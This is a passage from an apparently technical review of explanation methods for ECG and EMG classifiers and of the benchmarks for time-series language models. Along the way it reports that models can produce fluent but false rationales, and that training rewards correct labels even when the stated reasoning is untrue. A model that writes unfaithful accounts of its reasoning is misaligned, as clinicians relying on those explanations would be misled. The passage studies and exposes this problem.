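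In this example, each sign counts for 0.2 more when the other is present, but the two Shapley values don't show this interaction. Arends and colleagues see this as a general weakness of attribution methods, since many ECG diagnoses depend on combinations of signs. A raised ST segment (the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave) in leads V2 and V3 may be harmless on its own, but it points to a lack of blood supply when other leads show the opposite change.

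### A deletion test on ten voltages

Nobody has a correct heat map to compare these maps with, so researchers look for indirect signs that a map is faithful. The most direct test is deletion, in which they replace the points that a map marks as most important and see how far the score falls. Here are ten voltages, in millivolts, from one invented heartbeat:

0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0, 1.0, −0.2, 0, 0.3, 0.1

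The second to fourth values form the P wave, the sixth is the R peak and the ninth is the top of the T wave. A toy model computes its confidence that a P wave is present as 0.1 plus twice the sum of the second to fourth values. That sum is 0.4, so the confidence is 0.1 + 2 × 0.4 = 0.9. A faithful map would mark only those three points. The table shows the model's confidence after two points are replaced, either with values on a straight line between the remaining neighbours or with zeros.

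| Points replaced | Confidence with a straight line | Confidence with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Third and fourth (P wave) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Second and fourth (P wave) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Sixth and ninth (R peak and T wave) | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The test result depends on what replaces the marked points as well as on the map. A map that marks the R peak and the T wave fails, as it should. A map that marks the third and fourth points passes, with a fall of 44% or 67% depending on the replacement. But a map that marks the second and fourth points, which the model also uses, fails if the replacement is a straight line, because the line happens to restore the old values.

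A large fall can mislead too. Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025), in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, describe classifiers whose probability dropped from 1 to 0 after a minimal change, whichever points the researchers replaced. The altered signals no longer resembled the training data, so the fall revealed nothing about the points. They recommend running the test twice, once from the most important point downwards and once from the least important upwards, and measuring the gap between the two curves:

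gap = Σ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1) / n)³

Here n is the number of steps, Mᵢ is the probability after i steps starting with the most important points, and Lᵢ is the probability after i steps starting with the least important. The cubed fraction gives the early steps the most weight. The gap is zero if the probability falls equally fast both ways, and negative if the map's order is backwards. Šimić and colleagues also advise repeating the test with several kinds of replacement. In their worked example with four attribution methods, one ranked first when random noise replaced the points and third when the signal's average replaced them.

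### Four experiments on ninety networks

Arends and colleagues ran a deletion test and three others on twelve attribution methods, with 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients at the University Medical Center Utrecht. They used nearly all the ECGs for training and kept 1,351 for the final tests. The nine diagnoses were:

- normal (sinus) rhythm, and sinus rhythm that is too slow or too fast
- atrial fibrillation
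- first-degree atrioventricular (AV) block, which is slow conduction from the atria to the ventricles
- right and left bundle branch block, in which the impulse reaches one ventricle late
- low QRS voltage
- a thickened left ventricle

For each diagnosis, the team trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights, for a total of 90 networks. All were accurate, with an average area under the curve above 0.95 for every diagnosis. The experiments produced more than 1.5 million heat maps.

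In one experiment, the researchers applied all twelve methods to the same network and ECG and computed the correlation between the maps. A correlation of 1 means that two maps have the same shape, and 0 means they are unrelated. Closely related methods produced similar maps, with a correlation of up to 0.96 for GradientSHAP and a smoothed form of integrated gradients. There was little correlation between maps from different families of methods, and correlations within the Grad-CAM family were mostly below 0.10. Some disagreement is legitimate, because a gradient and a Shapley value measure different things. But a doctor who sees only one coloured ECG cannot know that another common method would have coloured a different part of the beat.

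For each method, they also compared the maps from the ten networks trained on the same diagnosis. Most methods had average correlations between 0.41 and 0.65. Guided GradCAM, which combines Grad-CAM with a gradient method, was the least consistent at 0.29, and SmoothGrad was the most consistent at 0.82. Even for normal rhythm, where only a few parts of the beat should matter, the average correlation across all methods was 0.57.

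Low consistency is a problem for anyone who hopes to discover new signs of disease from heat maps, since a sign might no longer appear in the maps after the network is retrained. It is weaker evidence that the maps are unfaithful. Arends and colleagues cite a principle that networks with identical behaviour should get identical maps, but their ten networks were only similarly accurate. One may have relied on the P wave and another on the PR interval, in which case faithful maps should differ.

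For the randomisation test, the team took one network trained to detect atrial fibrillation and replaced its weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This removes what the network learned about ECGs, so a faithful map should lose its old pattern. The maps from all the methods lost much of their pattern within the first three steps, as fast as the network lost its accuracy. Most ended with a near-zero correlation with the original map. Those from saliency, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation (another gradient method) changed more slowly and never lost all resemblance to the original. The team tested only one network, to save computing time, so the result may not hold for the other diagnoses.

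In the deletion test, the researchers took the points each method ranked most important and replaced them, 1% at a time up to 30%, with values interpolated from neighbouring points plus random noise. Replacing SmoothGrad's points lowered the area under the curve the most, to about 0.50, which is no better than chance. The area fell to about 0.65 with saliency maps and two other methods, and to about 0.75 with most of the rest. With Grad-CAM it was still 0.92, so the network could classify nearly as well without the points Grad-CAM had marked.

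SmoothGrad therefore did best on consistency and deletion but was among the worst when the weights were random. These results would make sense if its maps depend partly on what the network learned and partly on something that stays the same when the weights change, such as the shape of the ECG or the layout of the network. The first part would explain why deleting the marked points did so much harm. The second would also make maps from different networks resemble each other. A method that ignored the network and simply coloured the tallest waves would score a perfect 1 for consistency across retrained networks, despite being completely unfaithful. Readers therefore cannot tell from a high score such as 0.82 how much of the agreement comes from what the networks have in common and how much from the method.

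### When colour follows the height of the wave

Some popular methods come close to just colouring the tallest waves. In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) applied thirteen gradient-based methods to four networks, one each for AV block, myocardial ischaemia (a poor blood supply to the heart muscle), and right and left bundle branch block. They averaged the maps over many heartbeats and compared colour strength with voltage size. The average correlation was 0.69 for integrated gradients and 0.67 for LRP-ε, which traces the score back through the network layer by layer. Methods that multiply by the voltage produced much the same pattern for all four conditions. SmoothGrad had a correlation of only 0.02, so wave height probably does not explain what its maps retained in Utrecht.

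Gumpfer and colleagues then measured how much of the importance in each heat map fell where doctors should look according to clinical guidelines. For ischaemia that is the ST segment, which lies near the zero line between two tall waves. A random heat map would put 38.1% of the importance there, but LRP-ε put only 4.6%. Integrated gradients put 29.0% there, and also fell below chance on the PR interval in AV block. In right bundle branch block, where the relevant part is the tall QRS complex, it put 96.2% on that complex. Nine of the thirteen methods did worse than chance on at least one condition. When the researchers modified LRP-ε to use only the sign of the voltage and not its size, the share on the ST segment rose from 4.6% to 63.8%.

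This experiment tests whether heat maps are plausible. A map that coloured the R wave would depart from the guidelines, but it could still be faithful if the network had detected ischaemia from the height of that wave. The heat-map method seems the more likely cause of the colouring, because four networks trained for different conditions are unlikely to have all relied on the tallest wave, and changing the method without changing the network moved the colour.

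This criticism may still apply to integrated gradients, even though its maps lost nearly all their correlation in the Utrecht randomisation test. The method multiplies by the voltage, which makes the colour strong wherever the wave is tall, and random weights can make the importance positive at one point and negative at the next. Two such maps can colour the same R waves and still have a correlation near zero. Gumpfer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing strengths without their signs.

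### What a single beat leaves out

The Utrecht networks received only the median beat of each ECG, a typical beat that the recording software made by lining up and combining the beats in a ten-second recording. Arends and colleagues chose median beats because differences between beats would have made the maps hard to compare. In a median beat, the P wave and the QRS complex fall in about the same place every time.

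The median beat of recording B, the invented example of atrial fibrillation, would contain none of its irregular RR intervals, which are half of the definition of the condition. The fibrillatory waves would mostly disappear too, because they fall in a different place in every beat, so the main sign left is the missing P wave. The networks still detected atrial fibrillation with an area under the curve above 0.95, so one beat contains enough information for the label. But no heat map in the study could have highlighted an irregular rhythm, because the input didn't include it. Slow and fast sinus rhythm raise the same problem, since doctors define them by heart rate, which can be estimated only indirectly from a single beat.

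We therefore learn from these experiments about heat maps for beat shape, but very little about heat maps for rhythm. Rhythm is probably harder to show, because irregularity is a relation between beats and has no location of its own. A map that coloured every R peak would look much the same on recording A, which has steady beats, as on recording B.

Pantelidis, Ruipérez-Campillo and colleagues (2025) used full ten-second ECGs with all twelve leads in *ECG-XPLAIM*. On recordings from a source it had not trained on, their network detected 95.4% of atrial fibrillation cases and correctly ruled it out in 96.4% of the other recordings. They report that the Grad-CAM maps for atrial fibrillation highlighted the stretch before the QRS complex, where the P wave was missing. For fast sinus rhythm, the maps highlighted P waves and other points at regular intervals. In one error, the network reported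 atrial fibrillation in a patient with first-degree AV block, whose P waves come unusually early before the QRS complex. Pantelidis and colleagues think the network missed the P wave.

That reading is plausible and would help a developer choose new training data, but it rests on selected examples, and the paper contains no deletion or randomisation test. Deleting the points Grad-CAM marked hardly affected the Utrecht networks, so the colour before the QRS complex needs such a test before anyone relies on it. This gap is common, and Pantelidis and colleagues cite a review of explanation methods in cardiology in which 43% of the studies did not assess the quality of their explanations.

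### A more favourable deletion test

Fatima, Abadian and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification*, reach a much more positive conclusion. Their network sorts single heartbeats into five types with 98.51% accuracy. They explained its labels with Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. Removing the 20% of points with the highest importance cut the network's confidence by 42.6%, while removing random points cut it by 12.4%. In the reverse test, called an insertion test, putting back only the most important 30% of points restored 91.3% of the original confidence. When they randomised the network's weights, the correlation between the original and new maps fell to 0.18.

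The paper is a weak source. It does not report which of the two methods produced these figures or what replaced the deleted points. The network's F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) for a rare type of beat is 0.70 in one table and 0.77 in another. The discussion also contains a leftover remark about making the text look like a good journal article. Each signal window ends 94 samples (261 ms) after the R peak, but the paper gives the QT interval as 360 to 440 ms. Since the QRS complex begins only shortly before the R peak, the window must cut off the end of most T waves. The network's reported 14.2% importance for the T wave therefore usually covers only part of the wave.

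Even if the figures are right, they agree with the Utrecht results more than the two studies' conclusions suggest. In Utrecht, deletion also reduced performance considerably for every method except Grad-CAM, and most maps lost their pattern when the network's weights were random. Arends and colleagues based much of their criticism on disagreement between methods and between retrained networks, and Fatima and colleagues report neither comparison. A map can mark points that matter to one network and still look quite different after retraining.

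Beating random points is also a weak test. Fatima and colleagues found that 61.4% of the importance lay on the QRS complex. An abnormal QRS complex is the main sign of a beat that starts in the ventricles, and much of the rest of the window is nearly flat. Almost any map that marks the QRS complex would therefore do better than random points, even one that only followed the height of the wave. Comparing the maps with a wave-height map would be a harder test.

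The choice of beats can also raise the figure. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026) compares two ECG models trained on differently coloured inputs. Faithfulness scores correlated strongly (0.91 to 0.96) with the probability that the model gave to its label. For one gradient method, the median score was 0.698 on beats the model correctly flagged and −0.092 on beats it missed. One model's maps seemed more faithful, mostly because it detected more of the abnormal beats, and the advantage disappeared on the 20 beats that both models classified correctly. Fatima and colleagues averaged their heat maps over correctly classified beats. If they ran the deletion test on the same beats, the 42.6% is weak evidence about the maps a doctor would see when the network is wrong, which is when she most needs them.

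The heat map leaves out rhythm here too. It covers only the waveform of one beat, while the network also receives four measurements of the RR intervals through a separate input. A premature beat from the atria can look nearly normal and stand out mainly by its timing. If the network recognises such a beat from the RR intervals, the heat map cannot show that.

### Changing the signal until the label changes

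A counterfactual explanation avoids some of these difficulties because anyone can run the altered signal through the network and see whether the label changes. Arends and colleagues recommend counterfactuals as a promising alternative to heat maps but did not test any. The main difficulty is producing an altered signal that could have come from a real heart.

*UniCoMTE* (Li, Sencan and colleagues, 2025) builds the altered signal from pieces of other people's ECGs. If a network has labelled a patient's ECG as left bundle branch block, the program searches the training data for a similar ECG that the network correctly classified as normal. It then swaps in segments from that recording, each covering one stretch of time in one lead, and searches for the smallest set of swaps that changes the label to normal. The search makes random changes and keeps those that help. If that fails, the program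 tries single segments first, then adds more.

For 149 ECGs with abnormal labels, the program needed an average of 2.93 segments, and most often two. Li and colleagues contrast this with the thousands of numbers in a map of Shapley values. A short explanation is easier to read, but its length doesn't show that it is faithful or plausible.

Li and colleagues also tested whether an explanation carried over to other patients. They took normal ECGs that the network had mislabelled, generated an explanation for one of them and made the same substitutions in the others with the same wrong label. This corrected between 43% and 58% of the errors, depending on the label. The lowest figure, for atrial fibrillation, came from only eight ECGs, so one more correction would have raised it by more than ten percentage points. They interpret the results as a sign that the network makes the same mistake repeatedly.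 But the experiment lacks a comparison with randomly chosen segments, and pasting in almost any piece of another normal ECG might have corrected some of the errors.

Clinicians who reviewed the altered signals found several that made no medical sense. Some contained flat lines, which came from faulty recordings that remained in the training data after the team had removed 821 others. In two cases, the network classified the original ECG as showing a slow heart rate and the altered one as normal, although the altered ECG still had a rate of about 50 beats per minute. In another case, the alteration removed signs of left bundle branch block but disturbed the PR intervals, so the patient appeared to have AV block instead.

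The 50-beat examples explain a slow heart rate poorly, but they may be informative about the network. The network changed its label although the rate had stayed the same, so something other than the rate must have caused the change. This could be a real fault that a developer should repair, or a reaction to the splice itself, since no ECG in the training data contained one.

Splicing can produce signals that no heart could make. On any ECG, the voltage in lead III equals the voltage in lead II minus the voltage in lead I, because the three leads measure differences between the same three electrodes. Readings of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3 mV in leads I, II and III fit this rule. If the program replaces only the lead II value with 0.4 mV from another patient, lead III should become −0.1 mV but stays at 0.3 mV. A cardiologist might not notice the mismatch, but a network trained only on consistent leads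 could respond to it, and the explanation would then wrongly attribute the effect to a waveform.

Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues (2025), in *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations*, try to keep the altered signal realistic by fitting it to the patient's heartbeat. They use Shapley values to find the important parts of many ECGs and group similar recordings. From these groups they choose 27 real ECGs as prototypes, or typical examples, of five classes: normal, heart attack, changes in the ST segment or T wave, conduction faults and thickened heart muscle. To explain a label, the program takes the closest prototype of another class and stretches or compresses it so that its R peaks line up with the patient's. It then copies the parts that differ most into the patient's ECG, starting with 10% of the signal and adding more until the label changes.

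| Version | Share of the signal changed | Label changed as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Whole prototype | 98% | 100% |
| Only the parts that differ most | 80% | 100% |
| The same, after lining up the R peaks | 78% | 81.3% |

Mozolewski and colleagues call the last two versions sparse, but changing 78% of the signal does not show a doctor which part mattered. Lining up the beats also made the method less reliable. The two versions that ignored the patient's timing always changed the label, while the more realistic one failed in nearly a fifth of cases. The method succeeded in 98.9% of attempts to change an ECG's label to heart attack but in only 13.2% of attempts to change it to thickened heart muscle, a class for which the team had just 23 usable recordings to choose prototypes from.

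The alignment also causes artefacts. Where the prototype has no matching beat at the start or end, the program fills the gap with a flat line. Mozolewski and colleagues expect the later selection to discard most of these flat stretches. They also acknowledge that the method will struggle with atrial fibrillation. Because the program always keeps the patient's own R peaks, a "normal" version of recording B would have P waves, but its beats would still be irregular. The program therefore cannot produce the most natural counterfactual for atrial fibrillation, which is the same ECG with evenly spaced beats.

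### Models that work from similar cases or named measurements

That method uses prototypes to explain a label that the network produced without them. A developer can instead build prototypes into the classifier, as Rudin proposed for images, so that the label depends partly on the similar case. Arends and colleagues mention such models as another alternative to heat maps but give no accuracy figures for them.

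Mozolewski and colleagues accepted a recording as a possible prototype, or typical case, only if it had a single diagnosis and their network had classified it correctly. Of 2,198 recordings, 947 qualified. Many patients have two or more of these conditions at once, and no prototype chosen this way closely resembles them. A classifier built on such prototypes would have to label these patients by their similarity to people with fewer conditions.

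The usual objection to models built on named measurements, such as the width of the QRS complex, is that they are less accurate. Fatima and colleagues' comparison with earlier work lists a 2021 model by Malik and colleagues, which uses named features of the beat's shape, at 91.40%, about seven percentage points below their own network. This gap reflects a difference in task as well as method, because Malik and colleagues designed their model to detect extra beats from the ventricles, while Fatima and colleagues sorted beats into five types.

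Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of what a patient would lose. Of the 10,945 beats on which Fatima and colleagues report results, 9,059 were normal, so a program that called every beat normal would be 83% accurate and detect no disease. The share of abnormal beats that a model finds is a better measure. Fatima and colleagues report that in 2014 Zhang and colleagues used features such as the RR interval and the shape of the beat to find 79% of premature beats from above the ventricles and 85% of those from the ventricles. The new network found 84% and 95%. If the comparison were fair, using named features would lower the share found by about five percentage points for the first type and ten for the second. But the comparison spans twelve years of progress in training methods, and the two teams may have used different test beats.

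A fair comparison would train both kinds of model on the same beats, as Fatima and colleagues did. Their decision tree, a model that a person can follow from one yes-or-no question to the next, reached 89.40%. But its inputs were the 187 voltages of each beat, so its questions would concern the voltage at a particular sample and not the width of the QRS complex. A doctor could follow every step and still not know which feature of the heartbeat its result depended on.

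## What the most used test recordings can show

Time-series language models take a signal as input and answer in text. Researchers often use TimerBed, a set of tests that Liu and colleagues published in 2024, to measure how well these models read heart and muscle recordings. Its muscle recordings come from only three men, one for each possible label, so a model can score highly by telling the men apart. Its heart recordings come from thousands of people, but the models receive five-second pieces, some of which probably don't show the rhythm named in their label.

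### Six tasks scored on accuracy alone

Liu and colleagues sort TimerBed's six tasks by the kind of reasoning they think each one requires. They call a task deterministic if human experts chose the labels by examining the signals, because the experts must have followed some path from signal to label. They call it probabilistic if the labels came from direct observation, such as a note of what a volunteer was doing, and the signal also depended on people's unrecorded habits. They also call a task simple if it depends on one feature and complex if it depends on several.

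| What the model must decide | Type of reasoning | Examples in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an underwater sound recording contains a right whale's call | Simple deterministic | 30,000 |
| Which of seven lightning events a satellite recorded | Simple deterministic | 143 |
| Whether an ECG shows normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, another rhythm or too much noise | Complex deterministic | 43,673 |
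| Whether an EMG comes from a healthy person or one with neuropathy (nerve disease) or myopathy | Complex deterministic | 205 |
| Whether a computer is a desktop or a laptop, from a day's electricity use | Probabilistic | 500 |
| Which of six activities a person is doing, from a phone's motion sensors | Probabilistic | 10,299 |

The ECG and EMG tasks count as complex deterministic because, according to Liu and colleagues, doctors labelled the signals by combining several patterns. For neuropathy, Liu and colleagues list fibrillation potentials and positive sharp waves (both signs of muscle fibres firing on their own), tall and long motor unit potentials, and potentials with many phases.

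Liu and colleagues define reasoning as a sequence of steps from the signal to the answer, but they score only the answer, even though one of their prompts tells the model to solve the problem step by step. A high score therefore doesn't show that a rationale is grounded or faithful. *From Recognition to Understanding* (Qiu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses TimerBed only to test pattern analysis, and tests reasoning with about 41,000 questions written for that purpose.

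Some of the low scores, though, suggest that the models gave the same answer for every signal. When Liu and colleagues entered the signals as numbers and gave no examples, all four language models scored exactly 33.33% on EMG and exactly 25.00% on ECG. The team tested the models on subsets chosen to balance the classes, so a model that repeated one answer would get exactly these scores, while random guesses would average them but vary. Three of the four models still scored 33.33% on EMG when asked to reason step by step. If they were repeating one answer, they wrote new reasoning for each signal but reached the same label every time. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

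The data are still in use. In *TimeMaster*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write reasons for its labels on all six tasks. *Time Series Reasoning via Process-Verifiable Thinking Data Synthesis and Scheduling* (2026) describes the EMG set as designed to detect muscle disorders.

### Three men, one for each label

The EMG recordings come from *Examples of Electromyograms* on PhysioNet, a public archive of medical signals. The dataset contains one recording from each of three men, which a neurologist in Boston supplied to illustrate what an EMG looks like. The accompanying files give the number of samples in each recording, taken at 4,000 per second. TimerBed's examples are windows of 1,500 samples, so dividing a recording's sample count by 1,500 and rounding down gives its number of full windows.

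| Man | Label | Samples | Length | Full windows | Share of windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 44, no history of neuromuscular disease | Healthy | 50,860 | 12.7 s | 33 | 16% |
| Aged 57, long-standing polymyositis (an inflammatory muscle disease) | Myopathy | 110,337 | 27.6 s | 73 | 36% |
| Aged 62, disorder of a nerve root in the lower back | Neuropathy | 147,858 | 37.0 s | 98 | 48% |

The total is 204 windows, one fewer than the 205 that Liu and colleagues list. The whole EMG task therefore uses about 77 seconds of signal.

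Each label belongs to one man, so anything that distinguishes his recording also predicts his diagnosis. This could be the size of his motor unit potentials, which may reflect his disease, but it could equally be the background noise or the distance between the needle and the nearest muscle fibres. A network that learned to associate high background noise with myopathy could label every window correctly and then fail on the next patient.

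Dividing the windows differently can't solve this. The usual safeguard is to train a model on some patients and test it on others, but if the only man with myopathy is in the test set, the model has no examples of myopathy to learn from. A deletion test on the heat maps wouldn't help either. Removing the tallest potentials might lower a network's confidence in "neuropathy", but it would do so whether the network used them as a sign of nerve disease or as a way to recognize this particular recording.

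The uneven shares also make some scores look better than they are. A program that always answered "neuropathy" would be right on 48% of all the windows. Liu and colleagues trained eight conventional networks for comparison, and three of them scored 46.67% on EMG, above the 33.33% they give for random guessing. All eight scores are consistent with a test set of 15 windows, in which 46.67% would be 7 correct answers. If that set had the same mix of labels as the full data, about seven of its windows would come from the man with neuropathy, so the three networks may have learned only which label is most common.

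The most striking EMG result comes from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When Liu and colleagues showed it the signals as plots, it scored 33.33% without examples and 91.67% with a few labelled examples of each class. The higher score is consistent with 11 correct answers out of 12, in which case one more mistake would have lowered it to 83%. The examples came from the same three recordings as the test windows, so GPT-4o may have matched each plot to the man whose recording it resembled. It may also have learned real signs of disease, such as how tall an enlarged potential looks on this kind of plot. Using examples from other patients with the same diagnoses would separate these possibilities, because those examples would show the signs of disease without the marks of the individual recordings.

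Without examples, the plot-based method can do worse than chance. *Multimodal Collaborative Debate for Zero-Shot Time Series Reasoning* (2026) reports a score of 20.3% for it on EMG. Always answering "healthy" would score 16% on the full set of windows, so a model that strongly favoured that answer could score this low.

### What 0.375 seconds of muscle activity can support

At 4,000 samples per second, a window of 1,500 samples lasts 0.375 seconds. According to PhysioNet, the examiner put the needle into the tibialis anterior, the muscle along the shin, and asked the man to pull his foot up gently against resistance. The examiner moved the needle until it picked up sharply rising potentials, recorded for several seconds and only then asked him to relax.

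The muscle was therefore active for much of each recording, but doctors look for fibrillation potentials and positive sharp waves while it is resting. During a contraction, the much larger motor unit potentials tend to hide them. Some windows near the end may show the relaxed muscle, but the files do not mark when the man relaxed.

Suppose a model receives a window from the middle of the third recording and writes: "Neuropathy. Fibrillation potentials at rest and large, long motor unit potentials indicate loss of nerve supply." The muscle was contracting during that window, so the statement about rest is false. TimerBed still gives full credit because the label is correct, and a neurologist who read only the text might well approve of it because the reasoning follows the textbook. The mistake is easy to make because the prompt contains an instruction to determine "the type of the subject"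 but doesn't name the muscle or mention the contraction.

The rest of the rationale is hard to verify in so short a window. If a motor unit fires eight times a second, the window contains about three of its potentials, all recorded from the same place. Buchthal's method averaged dozens of potentials from different sites, because the height of a single potential depends heavily on how close the needle is to the motor unit's fibres. A tall potential may come from an enlarged motor unit or from a needle that happens to be close to the fibres. Recruitment is also hard to judge, because these men made only a gentle effort.

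PhysioNet's labels are the men's diagnoses, and its description doesn't suggest that a doctor labelled individual windows. The man with polymyositis was taking steroids and methotrexate, which PhysioNet says were effective, so parts of his recording may look normal. Liu and colleagues called the task deterministic, arguing that doctors had reasoned from the signal to the label. But for these recordings, the diagnosis may have rested partly on the patient's history, a biopsy or blood tests, and a model given only the window cannot reconstruct that reasoning.

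### Five seconds from a longer heart recording

The ECG data are far better. They come from a 2017 competition, which Clifford, Liu and colleagues describe in *AF Classification from a Short Single Lead ECG Recording*. Owners of a pocket-sized device held an electrode in each hand and recorded their own heartbeat for 9 to 61 seconds, 30 on average. The organisers published 8,528 of these recordings for training, each with one label for its full length.

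Each ECG window in TimerBed lasts five seconds (1,500 samples at 300 per second). A 30-second recording yields six windows, and each gets the label of the whole recording. Suppose a recording has a normal rhythm except for one premature beat after 12 seconds, and its label is "other rhythm". Only the window from 10 to 15 seconds contains that beat. The other five show evenly spaced beats with ordinary P waves, so a model that describes them accurately and answers "normal" is marked wrong on all five. To be marked right, it would have to use a clue unrelated to the premature beat, and any irregularity it mentioned in those windows would be invented.

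Such recordings may be common. De Guio, Rienstra and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced detection of atrial fibrillation in single-lead electrocardiograms*, ran commercial software on all 8,528 recordings. The software flagged premature beats from the ventricles in 11.0% of them and from the atria in 7.1%. Some of the team work for the company that makes the software, and no expert checked those counts. The counts also include recordings in which every second or third beat is premature, so almost any five-second window from them would show the pattern.

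Atrial fibrillation is more likely to last throughout a recording, but five seconds is short for diagnosing it. At 80 beats per minute, a window contains only six or seven beats, compared with 40 in the usual 30-second strip. The device records only lead I, which is not one of the best leads for seeing fibrillatory waves. Many owners held the device backwards, which turned the tracing upside down. A rationale that mentions fibrillatory waves in such a window could be true, but a cardiologist would often struggle to confirm it.

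Some of the labels are doubtful even for the full recordings. According to Clifford and colleagues, an outside company supplied the original labels, and a second reader checked about 10% of them. The organisers then checked all the recordings for excessive noise. For the final scoring, eight experts relabelled 1,129 recordings from the private test set, chosen because the leading programs disagreed about them. The experts often disagreed too, with a kappa of 0.245, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

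This relabelling reduced the number of test recordings labelled "other rhythm" from 1,015 to 683. In the public set, which received only a few corrections, the number fell only from 2,456 to 2,415. If the public labels were originally as unreliable as the private ones, several hundred public recordings still have the wrong label. A rationale grounded in one of these recordings would lead to an answer that TimerBed marks as wrong.

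The same kind of disagreement occurs outside the competition. *Reliability of single-lead electrocardiogram interpretation to detect atrial fibrillation* compares two cardiologists' readings of 1,843 ECGs from a screening programme for people aged 65 and over. Their agreement on atrial fibrillation had a kappa of 0.58. These were difficult cases, because a nurse and a computer program had already picked them out as possible atrial fibrillation, and they are also the cases in which a doctor would most want an explanation.

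TimerBed's ECG scores are hard to interpret for another reason. The eight conventional networks scored between 22% and 26%, while always answering "normal" would be right for about 60% of the public recordings. Either Liu and colleagues tested the networks on a balanced set, where they did no better than chance, or the training went badly wrong. The recordings don't explain the low scores, because the winning programs in the 2017 competition reached an average F1 score of 0.83 on full recordings. GPT-4o scored 43.75% with plots and examples. Liu and colleagues present this as a win over all eight networks, but it is weak evidence of reasoning because those networks had learned almost nothing.

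### EMG studies with more patients

Tatlidil, Ekinci and Boz (2025), in *Deep neural networks to classify motor unit action potential signals*, used needle recordings from routine examinations of 26 people, of whom seven had a myopathy, eight had nerve damage and eleven had normal findings. The recordings covered 96 muscles, so no diagnosis was tied to a single needle position. To keep the small, rapid changes in the signal that help to identify myopathy, the researchers stored 9,600 samples per second, compared with 4,000 in the PhysioNet files, and chose the samples to preserve the peaks. Their best network labelled 98.1% of the test segments correctly.

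That figure probably overstates how well the network would do on a new patient. Tatlidil and colleagues cut the signals into 3,152 segments of 100 ms, each overlapping the next by 50 ms, and split them at random into training and test sets, so one person's signal could appear in both. The overlap makes this worse, because a network trained on the segments covering 0 to 100 ms and 100 to 200 ms has been trained on every part of the segment covering 50 to 150 ms. The team trained on nine-tenths of the segments at a time, so about 81% (0.9 × 0.9) of the test segments with both neighbours in the data would have both in the training set.

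The choice of signals also made the task easier. Two neurophysiologists removed segments that lacked the typical features of their group, but a program in a clinic would have to handle such segments. The muscles also differed between groups. Of the eight recordings from the iliopsoas, a hip muscle, seven came from patients with myopathy and none from patients with nerve damage. Of the ten from the tibialis anterior, five came from patients with nerve damage and none from patients with myopathy. Since normal potentials differ from muscle to muscle, the network could have gained some accuracy by recognising the muscle.

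Tatlidil and colleagues report that an earlier study by Yoo and colleagues, which used a similar kind of network, labelled only 62% of segments correctly. This suggests the problem may be harder than their own higher score implies. Yoo's team then diagnosed each muscle or patient by a vote across the labels of all its segments, which raised the accuracy to 83%. Tatlidil and colleagues attribute their higher score to differences in the data and network design, but their random division of overlapping segments is another likely cause.

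Voting resembles how an examiner samples many potentials before deciding. It also provides a simple, partly faithful explanation. "Myopathy, because 31 of 40 segments looked myopathic" describes the last step exactly and shows the doctor when the vote was close, but it doesn't show what the network responded to in each segment. To find that out, researchers would need to compare explanations with measured durations and amplitudes in patients the network wasn't trained on. To test statements about fibrillation potentials or recruitment, they would also need recordings of the same muscle at rest and at increasing effort. Tatlidil and colleagues cite two studies, led by Nodera and by Nam, that trained networks on potentials from resting muscle and reached accuracies of up to 94% and 93%.

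Newer benchmarks for language models have not filled this gap. *HEARTS* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) drew 110 tasks from 16 health datasets and tested 16 language models on more than 20,000 cases. In its EMG task, models identify a person's hand gesture from signals recorded by electrodes on the skin. A model could do this perfectly without being able to recognise a myopathy.

HEARTS improves on TimerBed by having the models write short Python programs to analyse the signal, so a reader can rerun their measurements. Across all the health data, the models were much better at measuring than at classifying. The best scored 0.82 on extracting features but 0.48 on classifying the body's state, where a naive baseline scored 0.33. Specialised models scored 0.85 on the subset of classification tasks for which Li, Xiao and colleagues had published results. The tests did not include the newest language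 models of late 2026. The scores cover only the answers, so HEARTS provides no direct evidence on whether the models' stated reasons were sound.

There is much less evidence on AI explanations about muscle disorders than on those about heart rhythm. For ECGs, the Utrecht experiments tested heat maps, and other researchers have built benchmarks that check written reasons against the signal. TimerBed's needle EMG recordings come from three men, and the needle EMG experiments by Tatlidil and colleagues cover 26 people and measure only the accuracy of the labels. A fluent explanation about motor unit potentials may still be right, but neither data set gives a neurologist reason to expect that it is.

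## Training experiments that reward written explanations

TimerBed scores only a model's label, but developers have also used its recordings to train models that write reasons. The two main methods are imitation and reinforcement learning. In imitation, a model learns to reproduce rationales that a stronger model wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the reinforcement learning experiments on ECGs and EMGs so far, a false statement about the signal seldom lowers the score if the label is right.

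### Imitating GPT-4o

Langer and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTSLM*, added signal inputs to small open language models from the Llama and Gemma families. An encoder cuts each signal into short patches and turns every patch into a list of numbers. The team compared two ways of passing these lists to the language model. In the SoftPrompt version, they go into the prompt between the words, and the model processes them as if they were words too. In the Flamingo version, the encoder condenses each lead into a fixed number of lists, and extra layers inside the language model draw on them as it writes. Each extra layer computes

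new state = x + γ × softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where x is the model's internal state for the text, Q comes from the text, K and V come from the signal, and d is the length of the lists in K. The softmax sets how much weight each part of the signal gets. The model learns γ during training, and if γ were zero in every layer, it would write without using the signal at all. SoftPrompt needs more memory as signals get longer, while Flamingo's needs stay nearly constant, which helps with twelve-lead ECGs.

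Both versions rescale each signal to lie between −1 and 1 and give its original average and spread as text. The model has to combine the rescaled signal with those numbers to state the height of an R wave in millivolts. Langer and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be the best way to preserve scale.

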